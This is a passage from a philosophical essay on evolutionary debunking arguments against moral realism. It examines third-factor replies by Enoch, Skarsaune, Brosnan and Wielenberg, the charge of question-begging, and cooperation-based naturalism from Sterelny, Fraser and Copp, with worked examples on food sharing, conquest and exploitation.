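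The premise less clearly supports beliefs that have little to do with survival. Ip (2020), in *A Defence of the Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, explains that Enoch relies on a chain in which the goodness of survival coheres with the badness of pain, which coheres with the wrongness of torture, and so on. Ip objects that if "coheres" only means "is consistent", the goodness of survival also coheres with the claim that pain is good. Enoch therefore needs a stronger relation, in which the claims support each other. Even then, Hopster's complaint about cheating and stealing applies, and the goodness of survival seems to partly support conquest too.

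Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, starts from pleasure and pain:

1. Selection made people enjoy what helped them reproduce and feel pain at what harmed their chances.
2. People tend to value what they enjoy and to think badly of what hurts them.
3. Pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain is usually bad for that person.
4. So much of what people value is good, because they enjoy it.

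One example is the belief that a good meal is worth having. People who enjoyed nutritious food pursued it more energetically and left more descendants, who inherited the enjoyment and came to think of such meals as good. If pleasure is good, their belief is true. If selection had made us enjoy eating bark, we would have valued bark and, on this account, its taste would have been good for us. Selection could produce true beliefs about value without favoring an ability to detect it, because it produced both the valuable experiences and the tendency to value them.

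Skarsaune argues that line 3 is no threat to realism whether it is true or false, and he doesn't claim that it is true. If it is true, selection pushed many of our beliefs towards the truth. If it is false, many or most of our beliefs about value are false whatever their origin. For example, we would usually have no reason to take an aspirin for a headache or to prefer root-canal surgery with an anaesthetic. We would then be badly mistaken about value, so realism can't be faulted for implying that we would be.

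This is ingenious, but it doesn't establish how likely line 3 is to be true. Someone who set aside all her beliefs about value, and so gave line 3 only a 50 percent chance of being true, could not be much more than 50 percent confident that her values were roughly right.

Street objects in advance that the badness of pain depends on an attitude, because a sensation isn't a pain unless the creature that has it dislikes it. Skarsaune replies that realists only claim that value is independent of what people *believe* about value. A dog can dislike a sensation without believing that it is bad. He points out that the prominent realists Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel both think pain involves dislike or aversion. Berker (2014) adds in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* that nearly all naturalists base value only on desires and experiences such as pleasure and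 pain. If a theory like that counts as anti-realist, Street's argument applies to almost no naturalists.

A more serious limitation for anyone interested in convergence is that Skarsaune's account explains little about the norms on which societies agree, though it works well for aspirin. He admits that it doesn't cover the tendencies to return favours, admire altruism and favour one's own group. He thinks selection has less influence over beliefs about these, since Christians are taught to love their enemies, Nietzsche rejected altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favouritism towards insiders. But returning favours and helping one's group are two of the seven norms that Curry and colleagues looked for and found around the world.

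### Cooperation and rights

Kevin Brosnan's version is better suited to those norms. According to Korman and Locke, it relies on the goodness and adaptive value of cooperation, so it can cover obligations to people outside the family. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Selection favoured moral beliefs that led people to cooperate.
2. Cooperation tends to promote well-being.
3. Well-being is good.
4. So moral beliefs that favour cooperation tend to be true.

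Suppose two unrelated hunters each have a one-in-five chance of killing an animal on any day, and that meat spoils overnight. A hunter who eats alone has no meat on 80 percent of days. If they share, they go without only when both fail, which happens on 64 percent of days. Hunters who believed they owed each other a share would have been better fed and left more children. If well-being is good, then sharing was good in at least one way, as they believed.

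Line 2 is the weak point, because people also cooperate to harm others. A band of raiders may divide its loot fairly, and selection could favour the beliefs that hold the band together even if the raids cause more suffering than the loot relieves. The account therefore works better for what partners owe each other than for what they owe outsiders.

Wielenberg's version concerns rights:

1. Selection gave humans certain mental abilities, such as reasoning and language.
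2. Nobody can believe that she has rights without these abilities.
3. Any creature with these abilities has rights.
4. So anyone who believes that she has rights is correct.

A woman can believe that she has a right not to be killed, for instance, only if she can think about death, the future and what other people may do to her. The abilities this requires, including language, were useful to our ancestors, partly because language makes it easier to cooperate. They led people to believe in a right not to be killed, and communities that respected it probably did better. If the same abilities also give a person that right, anyone who believes that they have it is correct.

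Moral Apologetics, a website critical of Wielenberg's atheism, objects that creatures might have rights without believing they do, just as they might be able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem without believing they can. That is true, but Wielenberg can accept it, because his explanation only requires that everyone who believes she has rights does have them.

A bigger problem is that Wielenberg explains only why people are right that they themselves have rights, which is the belief they were least likely to get wrong. People disagree mostly about what rights include and who else has them. A slaveholder who thinks he has rights is correct on this account, but the same abilities let him believe that his slaves have none, which is false if line 3 is true.

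Ip objects to line 3 itself. Wielenberg thinks that the mental abilities *make* their owners have rights, but he doesn't explain how. Ip compares him to an astrologer who insists that people's star signs are necessarily connected with their destinies. Wielenberg answers that explanations have to stop somewhere. The comparison is a little unfair, since we can check an astrologer's predictions, and they fail. But Ip is right that Wielenberg explains the puzzling connection between moral beliefs and moral truths by relying on another puzzling connection, between mental abilities and rights.

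### Assuming what is in doubt

In all four accounts, the bridging premise is a moral belief, or at least a belief about value. Selection would probably have encouraged that belief whether or not it was true, because creatures that saw nothing good in survival, or nothing bad in pain, would have left few descendants. The debunker asks why we should trust beliefs that selection has shaped, and the realist answers by relying on one of them. Korman and Locke, in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism*, say that third-factor theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question against the debunker".

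Suppose a casino owner hypnotises his customers into believing that the casino's profits are good and approving of anything that increases them. One customer finds out and reasons that the owner gave her beliefs that promote the casino's profits, that these profits are good, and that he therefore gave her beliefs that tend to be true. Her argument has the same form as Enoch's, but it gives her no reason to trust the owner.

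Wielenberg has a case that seems to favour third-factor explanations. In Ip's version, Mario takes a pill that makes him believe that France won the 2018 World Cup, and the pill also acts backwards in time to make France win. Learning that he took this pill doesn't seem to give Mario any reason to doubt that France won. That is correct if he read about both effects on the packet. But if his only reason for thinking that the pill can affect football matches is a belief that the pill gave him, he is no better off than the casino's customer. A realist has no independent evidence like the packet, because the only evidence that survival is good comes from people's beliefs about value.

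Some philosophers think that Mario could still reasonably keep his belief, as long as the pill really makes France win. On this view, called externalism about defeaters, whether someone should give up a belief can depend on facts they can't check. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* argues that a third-factor reply is valid only if externalism is true, and that even if it is, moral realists don't meet the conditions for a valid reply.

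Michelle Dyke, one of the critics whom Korman and Locke cite, calls the mistake "bootstrapping". The usual example is a driver who wants to know whether her fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and counts this as a correct reading. After a month she has a perfect record, but she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers disagree about exactly what is wrong with her reasoning. A third-factor theorist needs to explain her mistake in a way that doesn't also count against his own reasoning.

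### Can we check any faculty from outside?

The realist can reply that a driver can check the fuel gauge by looking in the tank, but we have no independent way to check our most basic faculties. Shafer-Landau made this point about the senses, and it also applies to induction, which is expecting past patterns to continue. Induction has worked well so far, but only someone who already trusts it can take this as evidence that it will keep working.

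Korman and Locke accept this reply. They consider three things that "begging the question" could mean and find that none of them is always wrong. If it were always wrong to use a claim that one's opponent disputes, anyone who met a philosopher who doubted everything would have to give up all her beliefs. If it were always wrong to trust a source without independent evidence that it is reliable, we would need another source to check each source, and so on forever. If it were always wrong to argue from some beliefs to the conclusion that those same beliefs are reliable, we couldn't defend perception or memory either. They conclude, like Koon, that people may trust some faculties by default until they find a reason to stop, and they see no reason to exclude the moral ones.

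Berker thinks the hard part of Street's argument is the old problem of how to justify our most basic faculties without relying on them. He argues that evolution adds little to this problem and that giving up realism doesn't solve it, so it threatens Street's own constructivism too.

But the fact that a method can be justified by its own standards does little to recommend it. A counterinductivist expects patterns to break. His predictions have nearly always failed, so by his own method he should expect them to succeed from now on. Both induction and counterinduction can be justified this way, as could hypnosis in the case of the casino's customer. The realist still has to explain why moral intuition is more like induction than like counterinduction or hypnosis.

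Korman and Locke think the important difference is in what explains the beliefs. On their view, the customer's mistake is that she keeps using her beliefs after learning that she holds them for reasons unrelated to whether they are true, not that she reasons in a circle. We don't have to accept that beliefs based on sight are held for such reasons, because the best explanation of why I think there is a table in front of me includes the table. Third-factor theorists do accept this about moral beliefs, since they grant that moral facts neither explain those beliefs nor result from them.

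Justin Clarke-Doane doubts that this admission could matter by itself. He asks how learning where a belief came from could oblige anyone to give it up if the discovery doesn't cast doubt on whether the belief was bound to be true. Korman and Locke answer that the discovery can take away a person's reason for thinking the belief was bound to be true, even if it doesn't show that the belief wasn't.

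They support this answer with a story. Some Martians tell Jack that protons cause a certain kind of streak in cloud chambers. The Martians have never done physics and say this only because they like the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology guarantees that they would always have liked it. Jack's belief is true and could not easily have been false, since the laws of physics determine what causes the streaks and Martian psychology determines what he believes. But if Jack learns all this, he should clearly stop trusting the belief.

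A third factor doesn't help Jack. Suppose he hears that a proton has just passed through a cloud chamber, and concludes that there is a streak in it. The proton explains the streak, and it also explains Jack's belief in the streak, because he heard about the proton. He still shouldn't trust the belief, because he has only the Martians' word that protons and streaks are connected.

The story is persuasive, but Jack can ask a physicist and get his belief back by the end of the day. A realist who suspends all her moral beliefs can only ask people in the same position. She therefore has more to lose by following Korman and Locke's advice, but that isn't evidence that her moral beliefs are true.

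To turn the lesson of the story into a rule, Korman and Locke propose that you should suspend a belief about some subject if you think that no facts about that subject explain the belief or result from it. The rule covers facts about the whole subject because a belief can be acceptable even if the particular fact it concerns neither explains it nor results from it. For example, when you see a fire in the hearth and conclude that smoke is coming out of the chimney, that smoke doesn't explain your belief and your belief doesn't produce the smoke. The rule allows this belief because smoke you saw on earlier occasions helps to explain it.

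Korman and Locke admit that it is hard to say what a belief is about. If the belief that the sun will set in the west tomorrow is about sunsets, past sunsets help to explain it. But if it is also about the future, their rule would wrongly tell us to give it up, because nothing in the future explains it. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* argues that the rule is implausible on one reading and that a non-naturalist can satisfy it on the other, though with a different third factor from Enoch's.

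The exact rule is still in dispute, but any good rule has to permit predictions about the sunset and forbid Jack's belief about the streak. It is hard to find one that does both and also permits the third-factor theorist's reasoning.

### The remaining coincidence

Selection explains why people value survival. Suppose we also grant the realist's bridging premise that survival is good. It still seems a remarkable piece of luck that selection favoured something good, because the goodness of survival doesn't explain why selection favoured it, or vice versa.

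Enoch accepts that some luck remains but thinks he has greatly reduced it. If twenty moral beliefs each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty were true would be about one in a million. If all twenty instead follow from the single premise that survival is good, and that premise has an even chance of being true, so do the twenty beliefs together. Enoch also doubts that selection could have favoured anything other than survival and reproduction, and he thinks that other evolved faculties, such as our ability to do mathematics, depend on similar luck.

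The comparison with mathematics is doubtful. If three lions enter a cave and two come out, believing that one is still inside is useful because three minus two is one. It is less obvious how the goodness of survival would make it useful to believe that survival is good.

It is also unclear why the single premise should be given a 50% chance of being true. Street thinks there are a vast number of possible systems of value, and if a thousand of them were equally likely to be correct, each would have a one in a thousand chance. On her view, realists who are confident that the values they happen to have are correct resemble someone who is sure, before the draw, that a particular ticket will win the lottery.

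The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) replies that no chance process with equal odds for each outcome selected the moral truth. Many realists would add that basic moral truths could not have been different, but someone can still be lucky to be right about such a truth. Korman and Locke imagine Lois, who has a strong intuition that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. She then discovers that a hypnotist gave her this intuition because his coin landed heads, and that he would have given her the opposite one if it had landed tails. If the claim is true, it could not have been false, but Lois would still be lucky to be right about it.

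The post also says that the person who favours the lottery ticket is irrational but need not be incoherent. A realist can call her irrational because he thinks some facts about what it is reasonable to believe don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street doesn't accept such facts, so she can't make that criticism. This may be a problem for Street, but it doesn't reassure a realist who wonders whether his own values are like the ticket.

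Nobody seems able to say how large the coincidence is without making assumptions about value. Neither the realist nor the debunker can show whether the premise had a good chance of being true or only a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Explaining each half of a coincidence doesn't always remove it. Two friends may meet on a railway platform because one was going to a wedding and the other to a dentist. Each journey has a complete explanation, but their meeting is still a coincidence. The third-factor theorist is in a similar position if he can explain why people value survival, and perhaps why survival is good, but not why the two go together. Bhogal argues that the debunking argument can avoid third-factor replies once we understand the sense in which the match between moral beliefs and moral truths is a coincidence.

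Moral Apologetics describes a different coincidence, drawn from George Santayana's objection to Bertrand Russell. Russell believed that nature has no purposes and that some things are good in themselves. Santayana found it odd that a purposeless universe should have produced the very things that ought to exist. Wielenberg, in a passage Moral Apologetics quotes, agrees that it is "in some sense an accident" that we have the moral properties we do, but denies that this makes them any less real. He seems to be right, since people who win lotteries by luck have still won. The debunker can set aside Santayana's question of why valuable creatures exist at all and ask how such creatures could tell what is valuable.

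### What agreement can still show

If a third-factor explanation succeeds, the realist can keep her moral beliefs. But she has granted that fitness explains why societies agree, so their agreement gives her no new support for realism. The agreement can't support the bridging premise either, because societies would have adopted the same norms even if survival and well-being had no value.

Agreement between societies can still help someone who already accepts a bridging premise find out which norms are good. Suppose she thinks survival is good but doesn't know whether a rule about sharing food helps people survive. She thinks a society has a 0.8 probability of adopting the rule if it helps and a 0.3 probability if it doesn't. If three independent societies adopt it, the odds that it helps rise by a factor of about 19, which gives her good evidence that the rule is at least somewhat good.

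But this inference works equally well for Street, who can value survival without thinking that its value is independent of her attitudes. Someone who doubts that survival has any value will learn only that the rule helps people survive. The three societies provide evidence about food, but they provide evidence about value only if we assume that survival is valuable, which they can't confirm.

Korman and Locke think realists should respond to the debunking argument by withdrawing the concession that moral facts play no part in explaining moral beliefs. A realist who wants to use convergence as evidence needs to withdraw it too. Korman and Locke leave open the option of identifying moral facts with some of the natural facts already in the evolutionary explanation.

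## Moral facts as facts about successful cooperation

Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by size. The smallest balls are all green, so only green ones reach the bottom, but the toy selects them for being small. Third-factor theorists think true moral beliefs are like the green balls, in that selection favoured them because they were useful and they also happened to be true. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* contrasts this with a naturalist reply to Street, that selection favoured moral dispositions *for* being reliable, and argues that both replies are problematic. The naturalist reply requires moral facts that were useful to know. Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser think some facts about cooperation are moral facts of this kind.

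### Near-optimal norms

In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, Sterelny and Fraser (2017) call a set of norms near-optimal if it would bring a group large gains from working together and divide them in a way that keeps people cooperating. They think moral truths specify the maxims in such sets. On this view, "keep your promises" is true for a group if a near-optimal set of norms for that group includes it.

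They don't expect any group to have a single best set of norms. Which norms suit a group depends on its size, its way of life and how much its members differ, and a group may have to choose between larger gains and a better division of them. The norms are also rules of thumb that give people decent results in most situations, not the best result in every one.

The view is realist because opinions don't make a maxim true. If everyone in a village approved of blood feuds, the feuds would still stop people from trading and farming together. The facts depend instead on what people are like and how they live, and social scientists can study them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, for example, identified general conditions that help groups solve collective action problems. The repeated game in the discussion of fitness is a simpler case, since whether tit-for-tat benefits a player there depends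 on how likely the players are to meet again, whatever they think about it.

### How selection could favour true moral beliefs

Ignorance of facts about cooperation can harm people. Someone who doesn't realise that cheating drives partners away may soon have to hunt alone. So if moral facts are facts about cooperation, knowing them can be useful, which Street doubted because nobody can trip over a moral truth or be eaten by one. Sterelny and Fraser argue that our ancestors often depended on others choosing them as partners, and that the most reliable way to get a reputation for fairness was to be fair. As social life became more complicated, people could no longer settle every question about property or the division of labour case by case, so they came to rely on standing expectations and to resent anyone who violated them.

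Sterelny and Fraser describe three ways people could come to accept norms that actually help them cooperate. The first is through their emotions. A child who shares her food sees that the other child is pleased and feels pleased herself, so she finds a norm of sharing easy to learn. The second is by watching people who live by different norms and noticing whether they get help from their neighbours or end up in feuds. The third is cultural group selection, in which groups whose norms keep the peace do better than their rivals, so their norms spread.

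If this is right, moral facts help explain moral beliefs, which Harman doubted. Sterelny and Fraser think that people accept the maxim "do not be cruel" partly because it is true. They conjecture that if cooperation had depended on wide support for cruel punishments, we would have felt differently about cruelty.

Their evidence for this example is weak. They say that accepting the maxim helped end public executions, but European states hanged people in public for centuries while cooperating well enough to build cathedrals and navies. To show that the maxim spread because it was true, they would need evidence that the less cruel societies cooperated better.

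### Ancient astronomy and witch-hunting

Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of morality, because norms have other functions besides tracking facts about cooperation. Some norms merely coordinate people, as conventions about the meanings of words do. Others show who belongs to the group, or help an elite stay in power.

A norm can also survive because people expect each other to follow it. In a community that regards women as a source of pollution, a man who talks to women seems strange and unpredictable. His neighbours want him to believe that talking to women is wrong, not just to avoid it. He has a reason to agree, although the norm makes cooperation harder. Sterelny and Fraser suggest that small, fairly equal groups of foragers may have tracked the moral facts better than the subjects of the first states did.

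They compare moral beliefs with the astronomy of the ancient Mediterranean. In AD 200, people thought that the Sun and Moon were planets and that the Earth was not, and most of their general theories were false. They could still navigate by the stars, keep a calendar and predict higher tides at full moon, because some of their beliefs and skills were sensitive to what happened in the sky. If day length had varied differently with the seasons, they would have noticed and planted at different times.

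Beliefs about witches were different, because burning witches did not prevent the crop failures that witch-hunters wanted to stop. Even if the burnings brought the survivors closer together, persecuting people for supposedly tainted blood would have done that just as well.

An intermediate case comes from the Amazon, where some peoples forbid pregnant women to eat fish that eat other fish. These fish contain more toxins, so the taboo is useful, but it doesn't help people recognise the same toxins in other foods. Ancient astronomy was useful in many situations, and Sterelny and Fraser think moral beliefs often are too. People can recognise a good partner, or improve the atmosphere of a club or workplace, while holding mistaken theories about why fairness matters.

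One way to test whether moral beliefs are more like ancient astronomy or beliefs about witches is to check whether the details of a society's norms depend on the details of its problems. They should if moral beliefs are like astronomy, whereas almost any norm that binds people together would work if they are like beliefs about witches.

### When sharing is a duty

Food sharing shows how the right norm could depend on the problem. In a hypothetical example, five families in a camp hunt large animals and five families in a village grow yams. In both places, each family produces an average of one portion of food per day, and working lowers its well-being by 2.5 units. The first portion a family eats in a day adds 10 units and the second adds 5. Half a portion adds half as much, and any food beyond the second portion spoils.

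In the village every garden yields exactly one portion a day. In the camp each family has a one-in-five chance a day of killing an animal, which provides five portions. A family that keeps its own meat goes hungry on 80 percent of days and has more than it can eat on the rest. If the families divide every animal equally, they go hungry only on the 33 percent of days when nobody makes a kill.

| Arrangement | Daily well-being in the camp | Daily well-being in the village |
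|---|---|---|
| Each family keeps its own food | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| All work and share equally | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| One family stops working but still gets a share | 6.8 for that family | 8 for that family |

In the camp, a near-optimal set of norms would require people to share their meat with every family that hunts, and only those families, because a family that stayed at home and still got a share would do better than the others. In the village, sharing gains nobody anything and gives each family a reason to stop working. The villagers could refuse to feed idle families, but then they would have to watch each other and would still end up with the same 7.5 units.

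So it is wrong for a hunter in the camp to keep a whole animal to himself, but not for a gardener in the village to keep her own yams. The camp and the village don't disagree about morality if each applies its rule only to itself. Both might also have a duty to help a family that loses its food in a flood. Whether they have the same morality depends on whether we describe their norms as "share your food" or as "protect each other from bad luck".

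Anthropologists could use cases like this to test whether norms track the facts about cooperation. If nine in ten hunting societies shared their food equally and only two in ten gardening societies did, that would be evidence that sharing norms respond to risk. Cofnas's observation that all known nomadic hunter-gatherers share the meat of large animals fits this prediction, but the comparison also requires societies with a steady food supply.

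### Copp, Artiga and convergence

The philosopher David Copp has a similar theory. Human beings need to live in societies, but they have many causes of conflict. Copp (2012), in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, calls this the problem of sociality and says a moral code can reduce it by making people more willing to cooperate. The ideal code for a society is the one that would reduce the problem most if people there subscribed to it. In his theory, an action is morally required if and only if the ideal code requires it, so a society's actual code can be mistaken even if nobody there thinks so.

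*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends tracking without saying what moral facts are. Street treats the tracking account and the adaptive link account as rivals, but Artiga argues that both can be true. His example is the cockroach, which has small hairs at its rear that detect moving air. When a predator disturbs the air, a nerve fires and the cockroach runs the other way. This mechanism evolved because it made cockroaches run and because the nerve often fired when there really was a predator, and neither would have been useful without the other. Artiga concludes that showing how moral beliefs prompted useful behaviour does not show that their truth was irrelevant.

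He says this doesn't prove that moral beliefs track moral facts. It helps a naturalist more than a non-naturalist. If the belief that one should share meat is like the cockroach's signal, it is useful because sharing protects people from hunger. A cooperation naturalist can count that as a moral fact. A non-naturalist needs a further fact about what people ought to do, but sharing would have prevented hunger even if there were no such fact.

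These theories make different predictions about convergence. On Copp's theory, societies with the same needs and circumstances have the same ideal code, so their moralities should converge to the extent that they track that code. Sterelny and Fraser expect societies with similar problems to have similar moral truths, but allow that a problem may have more than one good solution. Both theories imply that very different problems may have different moral solutions. Artiga's argument makes no prediction without a theory of what the moral facts are.

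A naturalist could explain almost any result by saying afterwards that two societies had different problems, or that they had the same problem but it had two solutions. To avoid this, researchers would have to work out which norms suit a society before finding out which ones it has.

Cooperation naturalists can use convergence in a way that other realists can't. In the example of ten societies that keep promises, the evidence could not distinguish the hypothesis that they tracked moral truth from the hypothesis that they needed to cooperate. For a cooperation naturalist, these are largely the same hypothesis, so if ten independent societies adopted promise-keeping because it works, that is evidence that promise-keeping is right. But this inference assumes that being right is a matter of what works, and the ten societies provide no evidence for that assumption. Street could explain their agreement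 equally well without it.

### Conquest

The argument for identifying moral facts with facts about cooperation depends partly on whether the theory gives plausible answers in particular cases, and conquest is a difficult one. Suppose that a hundred raiders keep their promises to each other, divide their loot fairly and look after their wounded. Each gains 5 units of well-being from a raid, and each of their hundred victims loses 20. The raiders' norms produce a gain of 500 units within the group but a net loss of 1,500 overall. Sterelny and Fraser define moral truths by what would promote cooperation within a group, so it isn't clear that they can say the raid is wrong.

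Copp includes peaceful relations with neighbours among a society's needs, which counts against raiding. Gampel, in *Morality in a Natural World*, a review of Copp's 2007 book of that name, doubts that this is enough. Copp explains moral knowledge partly by saying that societies do better when their members have true moral beliefs. Gampel objects that a society might thrive by teaching that outsiders deserve no moral consideration, as many societies seem to have done. If that belief is false, a society's success is a poor guide to moral truth, and if Copp's theory makes the belief true, the theory seems to give the wrong answer.

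A naturalist could count the gains and losses of everyone affected, and then the raid would clearly be wrong. But the raiders deny that their victims' losses matter, so a naturalist who counts those losses has already taken a side on the moral question. Counting everyone's losses also makes it less plausible that evolved norms track moral facts, because cultural group selection spreads the norms of groups that do well, and some groups do well by defeating their neighbours.

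### Exploitation and fairness

Exploitation within a group raises the question of what it means to distribute the gains appropriately. For example, a town of a hundred people could adopt either of two arrangements. Under equality, everyone has 10 units of well-being, for a total of 1,000. Under the other, ten people work as servants for the rest. The servants have 4 units each and everyone else has 11, for a total of 1,030. A servant who left the town would have only 3.

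The second arrangement, servitude, produces more. It is also stable if the servants are too few to rebel, because they would be worse off if they left and the others would be worse off if they freed them. Sterelny and Fraser require the gains to be "appropriately distributed, and hence stable". Servitude meets this requirement if a distribution is appropriate whenever it keeps people cooperating. If the distribution must also be fair, the theory relies on a standard of fairness that it hasn't derived from cooperation.

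Sterelny and Fraser seem to hope that successful cooperation will usually be fair. They say that moral truths are stable because they are "fair enough to give almost everyone an incentive" to keep cooperating, and that an elite may prefer unfair rules but can usually live reasonably well under fair ones. The majority in the town would also live reasonably well under equality, with 10 units, but that doesn't give them a reason to accept less than 11. Exploitation often provokes resistance, but slavery still lasted for thousands of years.

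The naturalist could admit that fairness is a separate requirement and justify it by what people mean by morality. Sterelny and Fraser discuss such a method, the Canberra plan, in which philosophers collect people's central beliefs about a subject and then look for something in the world that fits most of them. Since people think that morality condemns exploitation, the best fit would be cooperation on fair terms.

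But then moral beliefs help determine which natural facts are the moral ones, which was Street's complaint about Sturgeon and Brink. According to *Street's Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, she makes the same complaint about Copp, who in her view relies on his own moral intuitions when he claims that codes which promote harmony tend to be correct. Naturalists can answer that every theory of what a word refers to must start from how people use it. That reply works for water because we have samples of water to examine, but here the question in dispute is whether the town's arrangement is a sample of injustice.

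### Several good solutions

Two sets of norms may also be equally good. Suppose the farmers in one valley take turns using a stream, and those in the next valley draw lots each week. Both methods are fair and prevent fights, but a farmer in the first valley who drew lots and took water out of turn would cause a fight.

Sterelny and Fraser can accept this case because they don't think that facts about cooperation determine a unique set of moral truths. They compare moral claims to descriptions of what somebody believes and wants, and borrow Daniel Dennett's view that two such descriptions can be equally legitimate if one is simpler and the other fits the person's behaviour more closely. A tie is more awkward for Copp, because he defines the ideal code as the one that would do the *most* good.

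The sensible answer is that each farmer should follow the method used in her own valley. Her duty then depends partly on what other people do, but not on whether they think it is a duty. Cooperation theories therefore predict agreement that some fair rule is needed, but not agreement on which one. If every valley in the world took turns, copying or common descent would explain this better than the moral facts would.

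### Why should a cheat care?

Some people gain by breaking norms that help everyone else. Suppose a trader is looking after a neighbour's savings and is about to leave the country for good. Nobody could trace him if he kept the money. On Arvan's theory, which bases morality on the individual's long-term interests, it may be hard to say that he should return it. Sterelny and Fraser can say that he should, because they judge the norm by what happens when a whole group adopts it. But the trader may agree that near-optimal norms require him to return the money and still ask why he should care.

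Richard Joyce thinks that moral claims imply that people have reasons to act regardless of what they want. When we say that the trader must return the money, we mean that he must do so even if he doesn't care about cooperation. Since Joyce thinks no facts could give people such reasons, he concludes that moral claims are untrue. Finlay (2007), in *Four Faces of Moral Realism*, distinguishes semantic, ontological, metaphysical and normative versions of realism. Joyce's objection concerns the normative one. Facts about cooperation may exist, be independent of opinion, and be what our moral words refer to, and still not give the trader a reason that applies regardless of what he wants.

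Street made a similar complaint about Copp. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, angra mainyu, quotes her conclusion that Copp's theory isn't realist in the sense her dilemma targets. Street thinks theories that escape the dilemma in this way fail to "vindicate moral requirements as objectively binding". The commenter sees no problem for moral realism here, because an action can be wrong without being irrational.

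Sterelny and Fraser also accept that moral facts don't necessarily motivate anyone. They say that evolution gave most people a "ballistic" commitment to moral norms, meaning that people don't decide afresh each time whether to follow them. Someone who could safely keep the money may still feel unable to do it. This commitment explains why most traders are honest, but it gives no reason for honesty to a trader who doesn't feel it.

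In *Morality in a Natural World*, Copp tries to explain how moral judgments can guide action without giving up realism. He distinguishes moral reasons from practical ones. Moral reasons come from the ideal code, so the trader has a decisive moral reason to return the money even if he doesn't care. Practical reasons come from a norm of living by one's own values, so if the trader values only wealth, he may have a decisive practical reason to keep the money.

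Joyce would probably say that this leaves out what people wanted from morality, since it doesn't settle what the trader should do when the two kinds of reasons conflict. Sterelny and Fraser's comparison with astronomy suggests a reply. People were wrong to think that the Sun was a planet, but nobody concludes that there is no Sun. We do conclude that there were no witches, because a witch without magical powers isn't really a witch. The question is whether authority is essential to morality in the way that magical powers are essential to being a witch. Sterelny and Fraser say that even if it is, there may still be facts very *like* moral facts, in which case the dispute with Joyce is partly about which facts to call moral.

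The objection also applies to other kinds of realism. In discussing Timothy Williamson's reply to Street, Clarke-Doane argues that even knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do would not settle *what to do*. If he is right, the trader could accept that he has a non-natural duty and still ask whether to comply. Non-naturalists often say that such a duty is inherently authoritative, but it isn't obvious how that would answer the trader's question.

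### If morality had evolved differently

Cooperation naturalists think they can explain why many of our moral beliefs are true. Max Barkhausen argued in 2016 that such explanations create a serious problem for naturalists who reduce moral facts to other natural facts.

1. Our moral beliefs could have evolved very differently.
2. If our beliefs are reliable because of how such beliefs evolve, and not by luck, the beliefs we would have had instead must also have been mostly true.
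3. Some of those beliefs would have approved of things that we find repugnant.
4. So the reductionist has to accept that some repugnant moral beliefs would have been true.

If killing their brothers helped Darwin's intelligent bees to cooperate, a cooperation naturalist seems committed to saying that the killing would be right in their hive. Sterelny and Fraser accept a milder conclusion of the same kind. They can imagine a world in which people rightly take pleasure in the suffering of bullies and freeloaders, because the pleasure encourages them to punish such people.

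Premise 2 is open to question. A thermometer can be reliable even if it would give wrong readings on the Sun, and our moral beliefs might be reliable even if those of intelligent bees would not be. But some scenarios in which we would have held different moral beliefs may be much closer to the actual world than the hive is. Hopster advises debunkers to look beyond evolution to other evidence about the history of moral beliefs. If some ancient war had ended differently, many societies might have been left with norms that allowed slavery and kept their members cooperating. It is much harder to claim that slavery would then have been right than to claim that the hive's norms would be right for bees, whose needs differ from ours. A theory that requires fairness can avoid the claim about slavery, but its defenders have to explain why people in that world would have discovered the requirement.

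### Moral Twin Earth

The naturalist might reply that the bees would use "right" for a different property, so they could truly say that killing their brothers is "right" in their sense without its being right in ours. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons invented Moral Twin Earth to show what is wrong with this reply.

They adapted it from a case about water. On Earth the word "water" refers to H2O, because H2O is what has caused people to use the word. On another planet, people might use the same word for a liquid that looks the same but has a different chemical structure. If they said "water is not H2O", they would not be disagreeing with us, because they would be talking about something else. The naturalist Richard Boyd thinks moral words get their reference in a similar way, from the properties that causally regulate their use.

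Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates the use of "wrong" has to do with an action's consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "wrong" to criticise each other and decide what to do, but the property that regulates their use of it has to do with duties. One of us says that it isn't wrong to kill one person to save five, and a visitor from Moral Twin Earth says that it is. On Boyd's theory, both may be right, because they are talking about different properties. But they seem to disagree about what to do, and would still seem to if each learned which property regulates the other's use of the word. Horgan and Timmons use the case to defend noncognitivism, on which the two people disagree because they express conflicting attitudes.

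According to Gampel, Copp first answered Horgan and Timmons by arguing that what a word refers to depends partly on what speakers intend to pick out. People on both planets intend "wrong" to refer to whatever property matters most, morally, in deciding which actions to avoid. So they refer to the same property even if one side has a false theory of it, just as people who thought heat was a fluid were still talking about heat. Horgan and Timmons replied that this shared intention doesn't guarantee that "wrong" refers to a natural property at all.

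Copp then suggested that people on both planets use "right" for what is required by the code that would best help the society to meet its needs. This would allow them to disagree, since they could be wrong about which code that is. But Gampel finds it odd to suppose that ordinary speakers already intend to use the word as Copp's theory says. Copp's suggestion would also make the theory true by virtue of what "right" means, whereas he presents it as a discovery like the chemistry of water. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *"Good" on Twin Earth*, also sees little hope for a certain kind of definition of moral terms, but thinks Horgan and Timmons's argument is mistaken.

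The problem matters for convergence because two species can't agree unless they are talking about the same thing. If our word "right" refers to what helps humans cooperate and the bees' word refers to what helps bees cooperate, our claim that sharing food is right doesn't confirm theirs. We would be like people in two distant towns who both say "it's raining here". Both may be correct, and a common cause, such as a large storm, may explain both reports, but neither report corroborates the other.

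## Whether third-factor explanations extend to artificial agents

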